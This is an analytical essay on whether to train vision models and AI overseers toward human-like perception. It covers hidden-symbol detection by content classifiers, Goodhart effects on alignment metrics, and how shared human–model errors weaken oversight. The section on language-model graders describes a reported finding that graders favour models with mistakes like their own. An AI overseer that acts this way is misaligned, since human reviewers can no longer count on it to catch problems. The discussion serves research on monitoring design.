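1. What an image means under a content rule depends on what people see in it.
2. Models see something different from people in images that matter.
3. Training a model to be more human-like reduces this difference, and doesn't merely raise a score.
4. The cost is acceptable.

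If all four hold, developers have a reason to train models for human-like perception as a separate goal alongside accuracy. The argument is stronger for content classifiers than for overseers. It also depends on whether "human-like" means that a model gets right what people find easy, judges the same things to be similar as people do, or makes the same mistakes as people.

### What viewers see as the standard

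A hateful word hidden in a landscape image does harm because viewers can read it. A rule against hateful content would not apply to a word in the pixels that nobody could ever make out. A classifier that enforces such a rule should therefore detect at least what viewers can see. Other rules depend on facts that viewers cannot get from the image, such as whether a photograph's subject agreed to its publication.

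The main difficulty with making human-like perception a training target is that people see different things in the same image. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) point out in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* that the pooled judgements of a large group may not represent any of its members. Suppose that one viewer in five recognises a symbol that extremists use to threaten a minority, while the other four see an abstract pattern. A model that learns to give the most common answer will not flag the image, even though the viewers who recognise the symbol may be the people it targets.

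What people see also depends on how long they look. Much of the human data on shape comes from showing people images for a fifth of a second, while the participants who read hidden characters often had to squint or step back first. Data from brief glimpses would set too low a standard for pictures that users can study for as long as they like.

Both problems concern whose perception should count, and under what conditions, so they don't refute the premise. A platform could base its standard on what viewers can see once they have had time to look and someone has pointed out the form. All five viewers in the example could probably trace the symbol's outline. Four of them don't know what it means, but a library of symbols can supply that knowledge. The premise then sets a minimum for what the classifier should detect, but gives no reason to train it to miss what people miss.

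Overseers mostly judge facts that don't depend on human perception, such as whether a robot has left a cloth on a hot stove or a program has sent a payment to the wrong account. Human perception matters only when an overseer judges something made for people to look at, for example when it checks whether a warning sign is legible.

### Would better models close the gap anyway?

The clearest support for the second premise is that people read nearly all of the characters hidden in realistic scenes, while VLMs read hardly any. A platform's users could easily read text that its classifier would miss.

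But closing the gap may not require a human-likeness target. One VLM could read most of the characters without retraining when it was given filtered and shrunken copies of the picture. General progress may also help, since four of the frontier models that Athreya and Malladi tested already match people in which silhouettes they get wrong about as closely as people match one another.

Earlier research gives some reason not to rely on general progress in vision models to make their perception more human-like. *Human alignment of neural network representations* found that larger ImageNet models were more accurate but not consistently closer to people's similarity judgements. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022) concluded that networks were becoming worse models of human vision even as their ImageNet accuracy rose. *Do Vision Transformers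 See Like Humans?* (2025) found a similar trade-off in ViTs, which matched people's ratings of distorted pictures less well with larger model size, longer training, stronger augmentation or stronger regularisation. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* also tested two VLMs, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on its new similarity judgements. Both did about as well as the better image encoders, and substantially worse than encoders with AligNet training.

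These results are less worrying for content rules than they may seem. They concern which objects people find similar, which parts of a picture people rely on and how bad a distortion looks to them. None of them measures whether a model can recognise a large shape, and a content classifier doesn't need to judge compression artefacts as people do. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier.

A more relevant limitation of the added views is that someone has to anticipate how the form is hidden. For example, people would immediately see a letter made of vertical stripes on a background of horizontal stripes with the same average brightness, but a strong blur would turn the letter and background the same grey. A developer who knew about the trick could add another filter for it, but a model that grouped elements as people do might not need one.

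The second premise therefore holds for hidden forms, but by itself it only supports fixing those failures by whatever method works. Training for human-like perception in particular is justified only if it has a further benefit, such as success on images that developers didn't anticipate.

### When the measure becomes the target

According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less informative once people optimise for it. Shape bias is a good example, since stylised training raises it sharply but barely changes the Configural Shape Score.

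Neuroscientists use similarity scores to compare a model's internal activity with brain recordings. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) optimised artificial data to raise these scores, then checked whether the data contained the same task information as the recordings. On some common measures, the data could score close to the maximum of 1 without containing that information. The score at which the data matched the recordings' information also varied between measures and between sets of recordings, so no single threshold can show that a model is brain-like.

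A network could also improve its Configural Shape Score without learning to perceive global shape more generally. Doshi and colleagues caution that their pictures reflect the biases of the diffusion model that made them, and may cover only some of the ways parts can be arranged. A network trained on the anagrams might learn only to recognise the nine animals they show, and only in black paint.

Similarity judgements are a subtler case. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026), researchers sorted training images into varying numbers of classes by splitting them along the main directions of variation in a pretrained network's vectors. They then trained hundreds of CNNs and transformers to predict these classes. The networks trained on very coarse classes matched human similarity judgements better than every other model in the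 comparison, including leading large vision models.

This could make models more human-like without requiring training labels from people. But it raises doubts about the measure. If a network can get the best score after learning only a few broad distinctions, a high score probably doesn't require the finer perception needed to read a hidden word.

The best protection against these problems is to test a model on something its training didn't reward. AligNet does well on such tests. Its models came to reflect people's response times, and they improved on all four benchmarks whose test pictures come from different subgroups of a category than the training pictures. For global shape, the best evidence is that the developmental visual diet made a network much better at recognising hidden shapes, although it never trained on such pictures. The third premise is therefore plausible for some methods,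 but even that network missed most of the shapes.

### Does human alignment make models more robust?

Sucholutsky and Griffiths make a broader case for human-like representations. They compared 491 vision models with more than 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. By one of their three measures of alignment, the five models closest to people averaged 59.9% accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that models easily mislabel. The five models nearest the average alignment averaged 10.3%, and the five furthest from people averaged 30.9%.

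The poor results in the middle fit a prediction they had made about learning from few examples. In their theory, a teacher describes a new object to a student only through comparisons, such as "it is more like the cat than the car". If the student's sense of similarity differs from the teacher's on a share ε of comparisons, each comparison conveys

C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of information. At ε = 0.1, this is about 0.53 bits. At ε = 0.5 it is zero, because the student might as well flip a coin. At ε = 0.9 it is 0.53 bits again, since a student who knows that nearly every comparison is reversed can reverse them all back. Learning should therefore be easiest with very high or very low alignment, which gives a U-shaped curve.

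If this is right, making a model slightly more human-like could make it worse. Sucholutsky and Griffiths suggest that where high alignment is impractical, avoiding alignment altogether may give better results.

However, their experiment doesn't test the theory very closely. The theory puts the low point at 50% agreement with people, but the statistical test measured how far each model was from the average model's alignment. Models with low alignment may do well for unrelated reasons. All the BEiT models had very low alignment and learned well from few examples, but they seem unlikely to have done so by reversing human judgements. Almost all the MobileNets, a family of small CNNs, had low to medium alignment and learned poorly. The curve may partly reflect which kinds of model happened to have medium alignment.

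AligNet's gains in learning from few examples are stronger evidence because they come from comparing the same models before and after training. However, some of these gains may come from the large teacher model.

Human-like perception might also make models easier to trust, since people could more easily check an overseer whose internal features they understand. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compared how well people could make sense of the internal features of six vision models. Features weren't more understandable in models that performed better on ordinary tasks, or in models that relied on the same parts of a picture as people (a rank correlation of 0.14 on one measure). The paper concludes that understandability depends instead on whether a model organises its features around the same broad categories as people. But with only six models, a rank correlation has to be about 0.89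 to reach statistical significance, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

### What it costs

The most obvious risk of training for human-like perception is lower accuracy, but the evidence is mixed. One version of the visual diet reduced accuracy, while another slightly increased it. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* argues that networks can be trained to rely on the same parts of a picture as people without losing accuracy.

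Training for human-like perception is likely to have greater drawbacks for specialised images. Medical models often depend on colour and satellite models on texture, so training either to rely more on shape could remove useful information. Burgert and colleagues cite a warning from research on skin lesions that a shape bias may be counterproductive there. However, *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* names medical imaging as an application that needs human-like interpretation.

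These positions are compatible if "human-like" means more than "biased towards shape". A dermatologist also uses colour, so a model that resembled one would too. The warning is a good objection to making shape bias a target in every domain, but a weaker objection to learning from people who are good at the task.

Human perception offers little guidance for some tasks. Sucholutsky and Griffiths give the examples of protein folding and drug design, where a model should match the underlying physical laws rather than people's sense of what looks similar. In their data, the link between alignment and learning from few examples also weakened on pictures of clothing, and more so on handwritten digits, which both differ from the everyday photographs used to measure alignment.

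Human data can also introduce social biases into a model, or even amplify them. The AligNet researchers suggest looking for ways to learn from human knowledge without adopting human flaws.

These drawbacks seem manageable for a content classifier. It handles pictures that people made for other people, so human perception is relevant to its task, and the developer can use a separate model for medical or satellite images. Copying human flaws is a more serious problem for an overseer.

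### When an overseer misses what people miss

Suppose that a person and a model check the same work for problems, and each misses 10% of them. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same problem in 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of cases. If they tend to miss the same problems, the share is higher. For two observers with the same miss rate *e* and an error consistency of κ, it is

joint misses = e² + κ × e(1 − e)

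With *e* = 0.10 and κ = 0.5, this gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%. Klein and colleagues interpret a κ of 0.5 as if the model copied the person's result on half of the problems. The two would then be wrong together on 10% of that half and on 1% of the other half, where they work independently, for an average of 5.5%.

The pair would miss 55 out of 1,000 problems instead of 10, although neither has become less accurate. A model that missed 55% of problems independently of the person would leave just as many undetected, since 0.10 × 0.55 = 5.5%. By this measure alone, a model whose errors are independent of the person's can be much less accurate and still be as useful as one that tends to share them.

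But the calculation assumes that the person checks everything and that either the person or the model can flag a problem. Many systems instead show the person only what the model has flagged, and act only if the person agrees. A problem then gets through if either the model or the person misses it, so the share of missed problems is 0.10 + 0.10 minus the share that both miss.

| Error consistency | Missed if either can raise the alarm | Missed if both must agree |
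|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

Shared errors do harm when the model can raise an alarm alone, and help when the model and the reviewer must agree. If both must agree, a model that notices things the reviewer can't see adds little, because the reviewer rejects those flags. The table assumes that a flag doesn't help the reviewer see the problem. If the model can point to the hidden word or the misplaced object, the reviewer may well see it, and fewer problems would get through. Even so, independent errors are most valuable when the model can raise an alarm without a person's agreement.

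The 10% error rate and κ of 0.5 are only examples. No one seems to have measured error consistency between people and models on real oversight work. A κ of 0.5 is close to the consistency between people on the 80 silhouettes, but people missed far more than 10% of those.

### Evidence on combining people and models

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) directly measured the benefit of observers making different errors. People and CNNs classified 4,800 images with varying amounts of added noise. The researchers estimated the correlation between two observers' underlying confidence in each label. It was about 0.4 between a person and a CNN, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two CNNs.

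Combining a person with a CNN was generally more accurate than combining two people or two CNNs, especially on noisy pictures. AlexNet was a partial exception because it was sometimes so inaccurate that combining it with a person was no better than combining two people.

In their equations, combining two equally good observers with correlation ρ gives a signal √(2 / (1 + ρ)) times as strong as one observer's. This factor is 1.20 at ρ = 0.4 and 1.08 at ρ = 0.7, so making the CNN as similar to a person as people are to each other would remove more than half the benefit of combining the two.

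Steyvers and colleagues show, however, that more correlation lowers the pair's accuracy only while ρ is below the ratio of the weaker observer's signal to the stronger one's. If the model's signal is 30% as strong as the person's, increasing ρ beyond 0.3 improves the combination. This exception matters less for an overseer that is about as good as the person.

The review *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* discusses complementarity, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone. Many studies find that AI advice helps people, but often only because the AI is more accurate, so people could do just as well by always following it. In those cases, apart from ethical and legal reasons, there is little reason to keep a person involved unless they catch something the AI misses. Training an AI overseer to share human errors would make it less likely that they do.

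Shared errors can also bias an overseer's judgement. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* had nine language models grade written answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. The graders gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, one large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% versus 41%). The experiment used only text and compared models with one another, so it is indirect evidence about vision. A similar bias could lead a human-like overseer to wrongly accept a scene that looks right to people.

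The same paper found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Training models to be more human-like could add to this. Models that had learned in different ways represented pictures quite differently before AligNet training, and much more similarly afterwards. Similar representations don't have to produce the same mistakes, and the AligNet paper didn't report error consistency before and after training. But if every developer trained on the same human judgements, a second company's model might become less useful as a check.

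### Three possible targets

The three meanings of "human-like" do very differently against the four premises.

| Premise | Accuracy on what people find easy | Human similarity structure | Human error patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers set the standard | satisfied, as a minimum | partly | not satisfied |
| Models differ where it matters | satisfied for hidden forms | they differ, but the link to content rules is unclear | most models differ, but this is not always a fault |
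| Training brings the ability | plausible, if new kinds of picture confirm it | satisfied for some kinds of generalisation, untested for global shape | no good evidence |
| The cost is acceptable | satisfied for both uses | probably, outside specialised images | not for overseers who work alongside people |

*Accuracy on what people find easy* means training a model on pictures that people recognise reliably, such as hidden words and striped pandas, and scoring it on whether its answers are correct. This target fits the first premise well and doesn't penalise a model for seeing more than people do. A model could still learn the peculiarities of the training pictures, as ControlTrace seems to have done, so developers would need to test it on forms hidden in ways it wasn't trained on.

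Human-like perception is a useful but insufficient training target for an overseer. Suppose a person and a model each miss 10% of problems independently, so both miss the same 1%. If training teaches the model to catch everything the person catches, and changes nothing else, the model alone will miss 1% instead of 10%. That matters if the person is tired or absent, but when the person also checks everything, the pair still misses 1%. To reduce that figure, the model has to learn from problems that people overlook, so the correct answers must come from something other than people's impressions, such as staged incidents, sensor readings or system logs.

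The example also shows why error consistency is a poor warning sign on its own. It rises from 0 to about 0.17 even though nothing has got worse, because the person shares all of the model's remaining misses. Developers who want to know whether an overseer adds anything should count the joint misses directly.

AligNet teaches models *human similarity structure*. This target has the best evidence of practical benefits, and it may help people understand a model's features. Its connection to content rules is weaker, since knowing that a lizard is more like a dog than a leaf doesn't help a model read a word hidden in foliage. It makes more sense as an addition to other training than as a remedy for poor shape perception.

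*Human error patterns* are the hardest target to defend. One argument for them is that a platform may want to know when most people would misread a harmless arrangement of shadows as a hateful symbol. But a classifier that needs to predict such misreadings should learn from people's actual answers, because error consistency doesn't distinguish between different wrong answers.

The measure also works poorly when a model is very accurate. Klein and colleagues prove that κ is 0 whenever exactly one of two observers makes no mistakes. Suppose a person is right on 90% of pictures and a model on all of them. They agree on 90%, which is also the agreement expected by chance, so κ = (0.90 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0. The model could raise its score only by making mistakes.

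Klein and colleagues recommend using pictures that people get right half the time, to separate shared errors from differences in accuracy. This is sensible for studying how similar two observers are, but it would concentrate a classifier's training on the pictures where people's answers are least reliable.
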